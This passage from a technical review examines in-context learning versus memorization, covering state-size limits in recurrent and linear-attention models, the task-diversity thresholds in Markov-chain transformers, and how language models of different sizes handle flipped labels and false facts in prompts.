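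This complicates another finding by Kirsch and colleagues, that transformers generalize to new tasks only above a certain size. They attribute much of this effect to state size, but widening a transformer increases both its state size and its parameter count. Wider transformers may also generalize because they have enough parameters to carry out the learning method. Separating the two effects requires changing the state size while holding the parameter count nearly fixed, as more recent work on recurrent models does.

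### What a fixed state can't do

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a network with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy random strings that contain more information than the state can hold. This follows from counting. A 10-bit state can take 1,024 values, and the network produces one output from each, so it can correctly copy at most 1,024 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, or about 5.8%.

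The theorem holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation, so neither can make up for too small a state. Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies long random strings. Its state grows with the length of the string, while its parameter count grows only logarithmically with that length.

Two 2026 papers derived limits on recall from this. In *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, Zhou (2026) proved that no model can combine fixed computation per token, a fixed state size and the ability to recall a number of facts proportional to the length of the prompt. None of the 52 architectures Zhou classified has all three properties.

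Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, showed that the state any recurrent model needs grows linearly with the number of facts and logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. For a simplified Mamba with one layer, they also derived the chance of recalling one of F facts, when F is large:

P(correct) ≈ Φ(√(S/F) − √(2 ln V))

Here S is the state dimension times the embedding dimension, V is the vocabulary size, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 1,024 symbols, the chance is 50% when S is about 14 numbers per fact and 98% at about 33. With a vocabulary a thousand times larger, the 50% point only doubles, to about 28. Trained networks followed the curve closely. However, Koren and colleagues kept the best of several random starts at each size, because they wanted to measure how much a state can hold rather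 than how often training reaches that capacity.

Real networks usually run into other difficulties before they reach the counting limit. For example, Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba networks with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed a hundred times fewer examples. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,400 bits, which fit into 45 ordinary 32-bit numbers, so Mamba had plenty of room to store it but was slow to learn the task.

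### More state, almost the same parameters

Linear attention makes it easier to vary the two quantities separately. It replaces the transformer's growing list of keys and values with one matrix of fixed size. For each token, the layer multiplies a key vector by a value vector to form a matrix of products and adds it to the state:

new state = old state + k vᵀ

The layer retrieves stored values by multiplying the state by a query vector, which returns those whose keys resemble the query. Other stored items interfere if their keys overlap with the query, so accuracy declines gradually as the state fills.

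Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained such networks on associative recall with a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The networks retrieved about S/32 pairs, where S is the number of entries in the state, so 1,024 entries held about 32 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto then varied the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million at each of three fixed state sizes. Most networks stayed close to S/32, except for some narrow ones with the largest state and some with lopsided keys and values. This is the clearest support for Kirsch and colleagues' claim, because a sixteenfold change in parameter count made little difference when the state size was fixed.

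The ratio also shows that the counting limit is loose. At 16 bits per number, 32 numbers hold 512 bits, but picking one of the 4,096 possible values takes only 12 bits.

Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) enlarged the state of full language models in *Triadic Linear Attention*. Their layers multiply each key and value by a second, short key, which turns the state from a matrix into a stack of matrices. A second key with eight coordinates makes the state eight times as large but adds only about 1% to the parameters. A small test network stored about 16 times as many pairs with a 16-coordinate second key, which added 8% to its parameters.

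The table shows results for language models based on Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention that can also erase and overwrite what it has stored. The recall score averages six tasks that require finding information in a text. The other score averages ten tasks that have no worked examples in the prompt and depend more on information stored in the weights.

| Parameters | State | Recall | Tasks without examples |
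|---|---|---|---|
| 381 million | 6.3 MB | 26.2 | 53.1 |
| 382 million | 12.6 MB | 28.4 | 53.4 |
| 383 million | 25.2 MB | 31.1 | 53.6 |
| 385 million | 50.3 MB | 33.1 | 53.4 |
| 1,360 million | 12.6 MB | 36.1 | 59.6 |
| 1,378 million | 100.7 MB | 44.4 | 60.9 |

In the smaller model, increasing the state eightfold raised recall by 7 points and barely changed the other score. But recall doesn't depend on state alone. With the same 12.6 MB of state, the larger model scored 36.1 and the smaller one 28.4. The smaller model still scored lower when it had four times the larger model's state. The larger model also trained on about three times as much text, so its parameter count may not explain the whole difference. Finding information in real text takes some understanding of the question and the passage, which random pairs don't require.

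How a network gets its extra state matters too. Sieberling and colleagues enlarged the state by the usual methods, such as larger heads or wider values, and adjusted the rest of each network to keep the parameter count about the same. With four times the original state, these networks scored between 27.3 and 28.5 on recall, compared with 31.1 for the second key. Two of the methods used so many parameters that the width of the MLP blocks had to be cut from 2,816 to 640.

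### Room that training leaves empty

A model can also have a large enough state but leave most of it unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted from tests on small networks that one linear-attention layer of the size used in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. When they trained single layers directly on 4,096 pairs, the better of two designs retrieved 3,442.

Language models with the same kind of layer did far worse. The researchers gave a transformer and a linear model, each with about 340 million parameters, a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how often each correctly predicted the next token of the copy. The transformer was right 95.4% of the time and the linear model 56%. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, the linear model did hardly better than the roughly 50% it got without the original passage, using only its knowledge of English.

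After some training on copying, the same linear model reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens, with no change in its state size or parameter count. But its accuracy without the passage fell from 49.4% to 22.4%, so the model had become better at using its prompt and worse at using what it had stored.

Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text provides little training signal for recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. When they repeated some sentences within the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, linear models improved by an average of 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents, but the models' general predictions became slightly worse.

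Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, is less optimistic. Linear layers learn to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back far more slowly than attention does, so even much longer training is unlikely to close the gap. The copying experiment shows that direct training can overcome the difficulty, but it makes the model's other predictions considerably worse.

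### What a few attention layers add

Hybrid models combine linear or other recurrent layers with some ordinary attention. Most of their layers have a small fixed state, so researchers can use them to test whether total state size is the deciding factor.

A typical linear-attention layer stores much less than an attention layer. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) estimates that the linear layer's state is equivalent in size to the keys and values of only 64 tokens. With width d and a key size of 128 per head, the linear layer stores 128 × d numbers in total, while attention stores 2 × d for each token.

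Replacing most attention layers seems to damage recall less than the working-memory view implies. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) finds that recall rises with the share of attention layers, while general language modelling hardly changes. But most designs reach about the recall of a full transformer with three linear layers for every attention layer. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) describes hybrids as often matching or beating full-attention models with relatively few attention layers.

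At 64,000 tokens, Sieberling and colleagues' hybrid with a three-to-one ratio carried 206 MB of state, about a quarter of their transformer's 805 MB. The hybrid still scored higher on recall, 43.7 to 41.6, so more state doesn't always mean better recall.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They found that both kinds of language model retrieve information in two steps. One head gathers each segment of the prompt into a single position, and a later head picks out the segment the model needs. Only a few heads perform these steps. In recurrent models, these heads spread their weight over neighbouring positions and so have trouble singling out the right one.

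To test this, they built a recurrent copy of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B by training each layer to imitate the original. The copy did nearly as well as the original on tests of knowledge but scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Restoring one attention head raised the score to 44%, and restoring a second in the same layer raised it to 50%. A question with four options contains little to remember, so the copy probably lacked precise retrieval rather than storage.

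### Recall is not the same as learning a rule

Most of this recent evidence concerns recall, while Kirsch and colleagues studied learning new tasks. Random pairs are the hardest case for a small state because they have nothing in common, so the network has to store each one. A task with a simple rule may need much less state.

Linear regression is an extreme example. The ridge regression formula given earlier uses the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. In eight dimensions these contain 36 and 8 distinct numbers, so 44 numbers are enough however long the prompt is. The memorizing predictor can work from the same 44, because the error of a stored vector wᵢ is

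Eᵢ = yᵀy − 2wᵢᵀXᵀy + wᵢᵀXᵀXwᵢ

and the first term is the same for every task, so it cancels when the predictor compares them. Even the small transformer in Raventós and colleagues' experiments carries thousands of numbers. A shortage of state is therefore unlikely to explain why it generalized at one number of tasks and memorized at another.

State may matter more when a new task takes a lot of information to describe. Once the evidence is clear, a network needs only 12 bits to record which of 4,096 stored tasks it faces, whereas the simple digit classifier above has 7,840 weights. A network with a small state might therefore learn to recognize stored tasks but have no room to learn new ones. Kirsch and colleagues' comparison doesn't test this, because at least the LSTM and the grid were trained on far too many tasks to memorize.

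Even for regression, the way a network retrieves information affects how well it learns. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which successive inputs resemble one another. If the query is unrelated to the examples, n such examples are worth only

n × (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the noise variance and k measures the correlation (it is 1 when the examples are independent). With ρ at 0.25 and k at 2, 100 examples are worth about 56. A transformer's state still grows with all 100, so its size can overstate how much the network has to learn from.

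All the networks made smaller errors when the query resembled the recent examples, but errors fell much more with ordinary attention than with linear attention. Letey and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention can give more weight to the most informative examples, while linear attention has only a compressed summary of all the examples.

### Storage and state as separate budgets

On the working-memory view, parameters give a network room to store the tasks it trained on, and state gives it room to learn new ones. "Model size" can therefore change the balance in either direction, depending on what grows. For a standard transformer, the approximate effects are:

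| Change | Parameters in the layers | State |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the MLP width | 1.7 times | Unchanged |
| Twice the embedding width | 4 times | 2 times |
| Twice as many layers | 2 times | 2 times |
| Twice the prompt length | Unchanged | 2 times |

The first two rows fit earlier results. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorization with wider MLPs, which add storage but no state. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning lasted longer with a wider embedding, which adds both storage and state. The third row fits less well, since extra layers also add state but had no consistent effect in the 2023 experiments. State was probably not scarce in those experiments, because by the formula the standard network had a state of about 13,000 numbers for a prompt of only eight labelled images and a query.

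A designer can thus increase the two capacities separately, by widening the MLP blocks to store more in the weights or by adding a second key to keep more of the prompt in the state. In Sieberling and colleagues' models, a larger state improved recall and had almost no effect on performance on tasks without examples, much as the view predicts. The two capacities aren't fully separate, however, because widening the vector that represents the current task also increases the number of tasks a network can memorize.

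## Storage or speed: evidence for two separate thresholds

The storage and speed views both predict that a network will generalize once it has enough training tasks, but they differ on the cause. In *A kinetic theory for the transition from memorization to in-context generalization*, Reddy attributes the transition to the relative speeds at which circuits learn "rather than capacity constraints". In April 2026, Gibson and colleagues, including Reddy, reported evidence for both causes in a single two-layer transformer trained on M Markov chains.

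The study found two task diversity thresholds. Above the lower one, M₁*, the network generalizes to new chains at some point in training. Above the upper one, M₂*, it should go on generalizing however long training lasts. Learning speed sets M₁*, and limited capacity probably sets M₂*.

### Four ways to predict the next symbol

The chains had ten symbols and random transition probabilities. The network had a width of 64, with 256 hidden units in each MLP, and it trained on sequences of up to 256 symbols. At almost every stage of training, its predictions were close to those of one of four ideal predictors.

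| Strategy | What it takes from the prompt | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol counting | How often each symbol has occurred | Expects the same frequencies to continue |
| Transition counting | What has followed the current symbol so far | Expects the same successors again |
| Memorizing from symbols | How often each symbol has occurred | Identifies the stored chain, then looks up the current symbol in its table |
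| Memorizing from transitions | How often each symbol has followed each other one | Identifies the stored chain, then looks up the current symbol in its table |

Suppose the current symbol is B, and C makes up 9 of the 100 symbols so far. C followed 7 of the 12 earlier occurrences of B. Symbol counting gives C a probability of (9 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 9%. Transition counting gives (7 + 1)/(12 + 10), or 36%. Both methods work equally well on chains that the network has never seen, but only transition counting uses the order of the symbols.

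Memorizing from transitions has the lowest loss on the training chains because it needs little of the prompt. With 128 chains, it comes close to its best performance after about 100 symbols. Memorizing from symbols takes about 1,000, and transition counting needs about 10,000 to do as well. Training on sequences of 256 symbols therefore favors memorization.

Every network started with symbol counting. The number of chains determined what it did next:

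| Training chains | Strategies in order |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Symbol counting, memorizing from symbols, memorizing from transitions |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Symbol counting, transition counting, memorizing from transitions |
| Above about 7,000 | Symbol counting, then transition counting for good (an extrapolation) |

In-context learning of new chains is thus transient only in the middle range.

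### An induction head and a task vector

Transition counting relies on an induction head. Its first layer attends to the previous symbol, as in a standard induction head. Its second layer averages the symbols that followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol, rather than copying the symbol that followed just one of them. The last MLP turns that average into probabilities.

Memorizing from transitions uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It works in three steps. An encoder, made up of the first attention layer and the first MLP, turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector λ. The second attention layer then averages these vectors over the prompt:

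φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous symbol, symbol)

The result, φ, is a task vector: a compact label for the chain that produced the prompt. Finally, the second MLP acts as a decoder, combining φ with the current symbol and returning the stored probabilities.

The encoder needs an MLP because addition would lose the order of the symbols. The prompts ABABABAB and AABBAABB both contain equal numbers of As and Bs. If λ were a vector for the first symbol plus a vector for the second, the two prompts would have nearly the same average. An MLP is nonlinear, so it can give the pair AB its own vector.

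To test whether φ encodes the task, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then made its predictions by applying the first chain's table to the current symbol of the second sequence. With 64 or 128 chains, swapping task vectors still worked, but the isolated circuit no longer reproduced the network's predictions well.

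One network can contain both mechanisms. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* studied six-layer transformers trained on three common Markov chains and many rare ones. Erasing the directions that hold the task vectors removed all the benefit of the prompt on the common chains but only 13% of it on new chains. Erasing a second, nearly perpendicular set of directions removed almost all the benefit on new chains and 2% on the common ones.

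### The lower threshold: a race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues varied the number of chains, recorded whether an induction head formed within 10,000 training steps, and found that M₁* was about 94 chains. They then trained 64 networks from different random starts on exactly 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and the others still had none after 50,000 steps.

They explain this split by treating the network's output as a mixture of two circuits' predictions, a and b:

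output ≈ ϑa + (1 − ϑ)b

Training raises ϑ when circuit a gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit b does. The learning signal that reaches each circuit is also proportional to its share of the output. At ϑ = 0.9, circuit a's share is nine times circuit b's. A small early lead therefore reinforces itself, even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. As in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network, adding tasks slows only memorization, so with enough chains the induction head dominates.

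Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation with two interventions. In the first, they cut the learning signal for attention to the previous symbol to a tenth, which makes the induction head form more slowly, and trained for ten times as long to compensate. M₁* roughly doubled. In the second, they sped up memorization by giving the network a learned vector that identified the true chain, and M₁* rose about tenfold.

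The doubling is smaller than the tenfold rise, but it is the cleaner result. Slowing one circuit changes neither the network's capacity nor the lowest loss it can reach, so storage limits cannot explain the shift. Supplying the chain's identity makes memorizing more accurate as well as faster, because the network no longer has to work out the chain from the prompt. Some of the tenfold rise may come from that extra accuracy.

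A simplified network, with attention but no MLPs, shows how the induction head gets started. Two numbers do most of the work. The first, δ, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and the second, β, how strongly the second layer looks for matches. Both start at zero, while the network is still counting symbols. Weak correlations in the data then push them up at steady rates:

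dδ/dt ≈ F/(3n)

dβ/dt ≈ I(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/(3n)

Here n is the length of the sequence, and F and I are positive constants that depend on how the chains were drawn. F is about 0.08 in this experiment. It reflects a slightly higher than usual chance that the symbol after A and then B is A again. Once β and δ are large enough, the loss drops sharply and the induction head is complete.

Since β grows faster, it largely determines the timing, which may be why slowing δ tenfold only doubled the threshold. The sum in the second equation is roughly ln n, so the time to form an induction head should grow as n/ln n. Increasing n from 256 to 1,024 symbols would make the process take about 3.2 times as long. Networks trained by plain gradient descent on sequences of a fixed length followed this rule. The rule did not hold for the main transformer's kind of position encoding, so the theory explains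 why an induction head forms but can't predict the figure of 94.

### The upper threshold: a wait that grows without limit

Between the two thresholds, the induction head wins the race, but memorizing still offers a lower loss and eventually takes over. Gibson and colleagues measured the wait from the moment the induction head formed until the training loss fell below that of ideal transition counting, which is impossible without memorizing. The wait grew with M approximately as

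wait ∝ (M₂* − M)⁻²

with M₂* at about 7,000. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains halves the distance to the threshold, from 6,000 to 3,000, and so makes the wait four times as long. At 6,000 chains, it would be 36 times as long as at 1,000.

The threshold of 7,000 is the point where the fitted curve goes to infinity, so it is an extrapolation. No finite run could confirm it directly, because a network that is still generalizing might yet switch. A second estimate, from the share of chains that networks eventually memorize, gave about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues consider the two consistent, but the difference matters a lot for the wait:

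| Training chains | Wait if M₂* is 7,000 | Wait if M₂* is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 6,000 | 36 | Never ends |

(These figures are relative to the wait at 1,000 chains and leave out an offset that the original fit includes.)

The second estimate also shows what happens when a network is trained on more chains than it can store, which the regression experiments did not settle. Beyond about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell as M rose. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network predicted it noticeably better than ideal transition counting would.

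The figure of 256 fits a rough storage estimate. The network's two layers have about 90,000 parameters, and each chain has 90 free probabilities, nine for each of the ten symbols. At 2 bits per parameter and 8 bits per probability, the network could store about 250 chains. The match is this close partly by luck, since both constants are uncertain. Still, 7,000 chains are far more than the network could store accurately under any of the capacity estimates given earlier.

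So M₂* seems to be the point where storing the chains that fit is no longer worthwhile, and probably not the point where the chains stop fitting. If the network stored 250 of 7,000 chains, it would improve its predictions on fewer than 4% of sequences, and it would also have to recognize when none of its stored chains applied. Capacity still limits what the network memorizes, but less strictly than the storage view assumes.

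### Could a shortage of data explain it?

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) propose in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that the amount of training data determines when generalizing ends. They studied the urn task with topics in place of urns and words in place of colours. A training set contains N documents of T words each, and each document comes from one of M topics over a vocabulary of V words.

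They calculated how well the best possible learner could do if it had to work out the topics from the documents. Its average loss exceeds that of the memorizing predictor by about

M(V − 1)/(2NT)

which is half the number of unknown probabilities divided by the number of training words. Memorizing therefore becomes worthwhile once there are more training words than probabilities to learn, or when NT is about MV. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, that takes about 128 documents.

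The general method is much simpler, since it only turns word counts into predictions. A learner can estimate it from an amount of data that depends on V but not on M. With enough topics, the learner generalizes first, and continues to do so over a range of dataset sizes that widens in proportion to M. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely, without any fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning is inevitably lost as the training data grow, unless something limits the model's parameters or its training.

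That exception allows for M₂*, and a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the Markov chain results. If the same rule applies there, 7,000 chains with 90 free probabilities each would require about 630,000 training symbols in total. Gibson and colleagues trained the network on over 32,000 symbols per step, so it passed that number after about 20 of the million steps in their main runs.

The two accounts also differ in how the wait grows with M. If the wait depended only on the amount of data, it would grow in proportion to M. Both accounts predict a fourfold increase from 1,000 to 4,000 chains. From 4,000 to 6,000, a proportional wait would grow by half, while the fitted curve grows ninefold. So the evidence for a capacity limit depends mostly on runs close to the threshold, which take the longest.

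*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* also provides evidence that data matters more than capacity. When its rare tasks shared a fixed portion of the data, widening the network from 32 to 512 only delayed the switch to generalizing. But a task that occurs less often also takes longer to memorize, so the shortage of data per task may have acted through learning speed, as at M₁*, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about M₂*.

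### Which parts of the network set the upper threshold

To find what limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model that contains only the task recognition head. They gave the encoder each pair of neighbouring symbols directly and replaced the second attention layer with a plain average. This model can't form an induction head. Its equivalent of M₂* is the number of chains at which it can no longer reach a lower training loss than ideal transition counting within 400,000 training steps.

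They then varied three parts:

| Part | Change | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder MLP | Two hidden layers instead of one | Almost none |
| Task vector | More coordinates | Roughly exponential growth, up to about 100 coordinates |
| Decoder MLP | One hidden layer instead of two | Falls about tenfold |

This makes sense given what each part has to do. The encoder handles only 100 possible pairs, however many chains there are. The task vector has to distinguish the chains from one another, and a few more coordinates make room for many more distinguishable labels. The decoder has the hardest job, because it must hold the tables themselves and return the right row. (The exponential growth recalls Basareh and colleagues' result for the number of facts that a one-layer network can store, though they measured error-free recall.)

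The limit of about 100 coordinates comes from the number of symbol pairs, 10 × 10. A vector of that size can record how often every pair has occurred, which is all the information the decoder needs for transition counting. When Gibson and colleagues trained wide reduced models on a very large number of chains, the models generalized almost perfectly without an induction head. The full transformer could do so too. When they forced its second attention layer to average evenly over the prompt, it still went through all four strategies, provided that its width exceeded 100. Models that rely on a task vector therefore memorize when the vector is too narrow to hold the full counts, not simply because they use one.

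The reduced model predicts trends better than actual numbers. With one hidden layer in its decoder, as in the full transformer, its threshold was only on the order of 100 chains. Part of the gap between that and 7,000 may come from the method, since one figure describes runs of a fixed length and the other is extrapolated to unlimited training.

### What a larger model should do

If these trends hold in full transformers, a larger model should have a higher M₂*, because it has a more powerful decoder and a wider residual stream to carry the task vector. The effect of size on M₁* is harder to predict, because extra size may speed up both circuits.

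The likely result is a wider range of M in which in-context learning is transient. Suppose a larger model doubled M₁* from 94 to 188 and raised M₂* tenfold, from 7,000 to 70,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that the effect of size would depend on the data:

| Training chains | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Generalizes, then memorizes | Memorizes directly |
| 1,000 | Generalizes, then memorizes | Generalizes, then memorizes |
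| 20,000 | Keeps generalizing | Generalizes, then memorizes |
| 100,000 | Keeps generalizing | Keeps generalizing |

This is an inference, since Gibson and colleagues measured how the threshold depends on size only in the reduced model. They trained full transformers with a range of other settings and found the same four strategies in all the two-layer ones, but they didn't estimate M₂* for each. The regression results also don't fit the prediction well. Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold by which solution the model approaches with additional data, so it is closer to M₂* than to M₁*. Yet widening their base network didn't visibly move it.

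Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide more direct evidence on size. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. The larger models learned to produce good images sooner, and also began to reproduce their training images sooner. A larger training set delayed the copying. Beyond a certain number of images, which depended on model size, the network wasn't expressive enough to memorize at all.

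*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) likewise found that diffusion models with more parameters kept memorizing at training-set sizes where smaller models generalized. Gibson and colleagues see the same pattern as in their transformer: an early time when the model generalizes, a later time when it memorizes, and a separate limit that depends on the model. The parallel is only partial, because the diffusion experiments tested whether a model copies its training images or produces new ones, not whether it can learn a new task from a prompt.

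## How trained language models of different sizes weigh the prompt against stored knowledge

In the experiments on small transformers, larger networks mostly memorized more. But in the best-known result on full language models, larger models are more likely to follow examples in the prompt that contradict what they learned in training. More recent studies find that larger models are less likely to follow the prompt when it contradicts a single fact.

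### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues tested five families of language models on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples per class. In one experiment, they flipped the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. Accuracy therefore stays at its usual level if a model ignores the flipped labels and falls below 50% if it follows them.

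| Models | Parameters | Lowest accuracy with all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | About chance |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | Undisclosed | 22.5% |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 31% |
| Flan-PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | About chance |

With correct labels, text-davinci-002 scored 90.3%. Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels were flipped. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. The pattern is less consistent across model families. Wei and colleagues class the largest GPT-3 model as "small" because its accuracy never fell clearly below chance, so the claim about size is partly circular.

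A second experiment replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". These words have no stored meaning that could conflict with the examples, so the test measures whether a model can learn a new labelling at all. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it only at 540 billion.

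Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, almost matching the 62-billion-parameter model. But no Flan-PaLM model overrode flipped labels. So tuning made the models better at learning new labels but more reliant on the usual meaning of familiar ones. Instruction tuning doesn't always increase this reliance, since text-davinci-002 overrode flipped labels and also belongs to a family of instruction-tuned models.

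### Recognizing a task or learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two ways a model can use examples. In task recognition, the model uses them only to identify a task it already knows. In task learning, it learns a new rule from them. The researchers isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels from the usual set. They isolated learning by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt.

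One study tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets. It measured task recognition, in which a model identifies the task from the prompt and applies what it learned in training, and task learning, in which it picks up the link between inputs and labels from the examples. Even the smallest models could recognize tasks. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance on recognition, and recognition accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew. Task learning improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary prompts.

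Recognition resembles the memorizing predictor, and task learning resembles the generalizing one. By this analogy, larger language models move towards generalizing, unlike many of the toy networks. The match is loose, however, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, a model might handle arbitrary labels by mapping them back to concepts from training, which would be a more advanced form of recognition.

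### Newer models flip labels at smaller sizes

Parameter count has become a worse guide to this ability since 2023. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't override the meanings of labels. That conclusion rests on an "override rate" that counts answers matching both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are more informative. These are for film reviews:

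| Model | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 63.0% |

After eight flipped examples, the base Llama model gave the flipped label in more than 60% of its answers. The largest GPT-3 model, over 20 times its size, did no better than chance with 32 examples, though that figure is an average across several tasks. The instruction-tuned Llama followed the flipped labels less often than its base model, as did Flan-PaLM. The Gemma models show no steady trend with size.

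The base Llama's accuracy was 66.4% at four examples and was still dropping quickly at eight. A model that fails to flip may therefore only have been given too short a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, some of them recurrent, can learn flipped labels on some tasks.

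### More features, more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory of why a larger model would be easier to mislead, based on linear regression with one linear-attention layer. They measure the network's size by the rank r of its attention matrix, the number of independent input directions it can use. The best network of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest.

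If the training prompts are long, its squared error on a new prompt with n examples is approximately

X + [(r + 1)S + rX + rσ²]/n

S is the variance of the part of the answer that depends on directions the network uses, X is the variance of the part that depends on directions it doesn't use, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. A larger r reduces X but increases the terms in brackets, because each extra direction adds noise from a limited number of examples. The table applies the formula to a prompt of 16 examples. Each set of four directions that matters contributes a variance of 1.

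| Directions that matter | Label noise σ² | Error at rank 4 | Error at rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| First four | 1 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| All eight | 0 | 1.56 | 1.13 |
| All eight | 1 | 1.81 | 1.63 |

The larger network does worse when the extra directions are irrelevant and better when they matter. A second model, in which size is the number of attention heads, has the same trade-off. Shi and colleagues tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. The effect was at least as strong in base models as in chat models.

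The theory explains sensitivity to scattered errors better than it explains how models override stored meanings. In the regression task, the network has no stored meanings to override. Flipping every label changes the coefficients w to −w, which is an equally likely task, so a network of any rank would follow the flipped labels. The theory's noise terms also shrink as the prompt gets longer, whereas flipped examples affect language models more as more of them are added.

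### Irrelevant words and false statements

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) distinguish noise from contradiction in *Better and Worse with Scale*. They put a short text before a factual question and measured how much the text raised the score of a wrong answer it contained, using seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The score is a logit, which the model converts into a probability. Adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds against a word whose logit is unchanged by about 2.7.

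When the text was a random word, such as "calculator", the average boost to that word rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest (in odds, from a factor of about 2 to about 7). When the text was a false answer to the question, the boost fell from 9.69 to 2.30 (in odds, from a factor of about 16,000 to about 10). The Pythia models showed the same two trends.

Larger models picked up more irrelevant material, which fits Shi and colleagues' theory. They also resisted the contradiction more, which conflicts with a simple reading of the flipped-label results. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that copying and filtering by meaning both get stronger with size, though they didn't look for the circuits responsible.

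In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons, on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the stored answer (here, Warsaw) more often. The rank correlation between model size and the share of stored answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that the share always rose with size.

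| Type of fact | Correlation with size | Average share of stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 0.43 | 58% |
| World capitals | 0.48 | 30% |
| Company headquarters | 0.77 | 7% |
| Athletes' sports | 0.80 | 22% |
| Book authors | 0.81 | 18% |
| Company founders | 0.81 | 7% |

Some of this correlation exists because larger models have memorized more of the tested facts. Even with no false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name who wrote any of the books in the test, so they had no stored answer to give instead of the prompt's. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct answer for at least 85% of the capitals and languages, and for those facts the correlation with size was much weaker. It was still positive, so larger models probably give stored answers somewhat more often even when smaller models have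 also memorized the fact.

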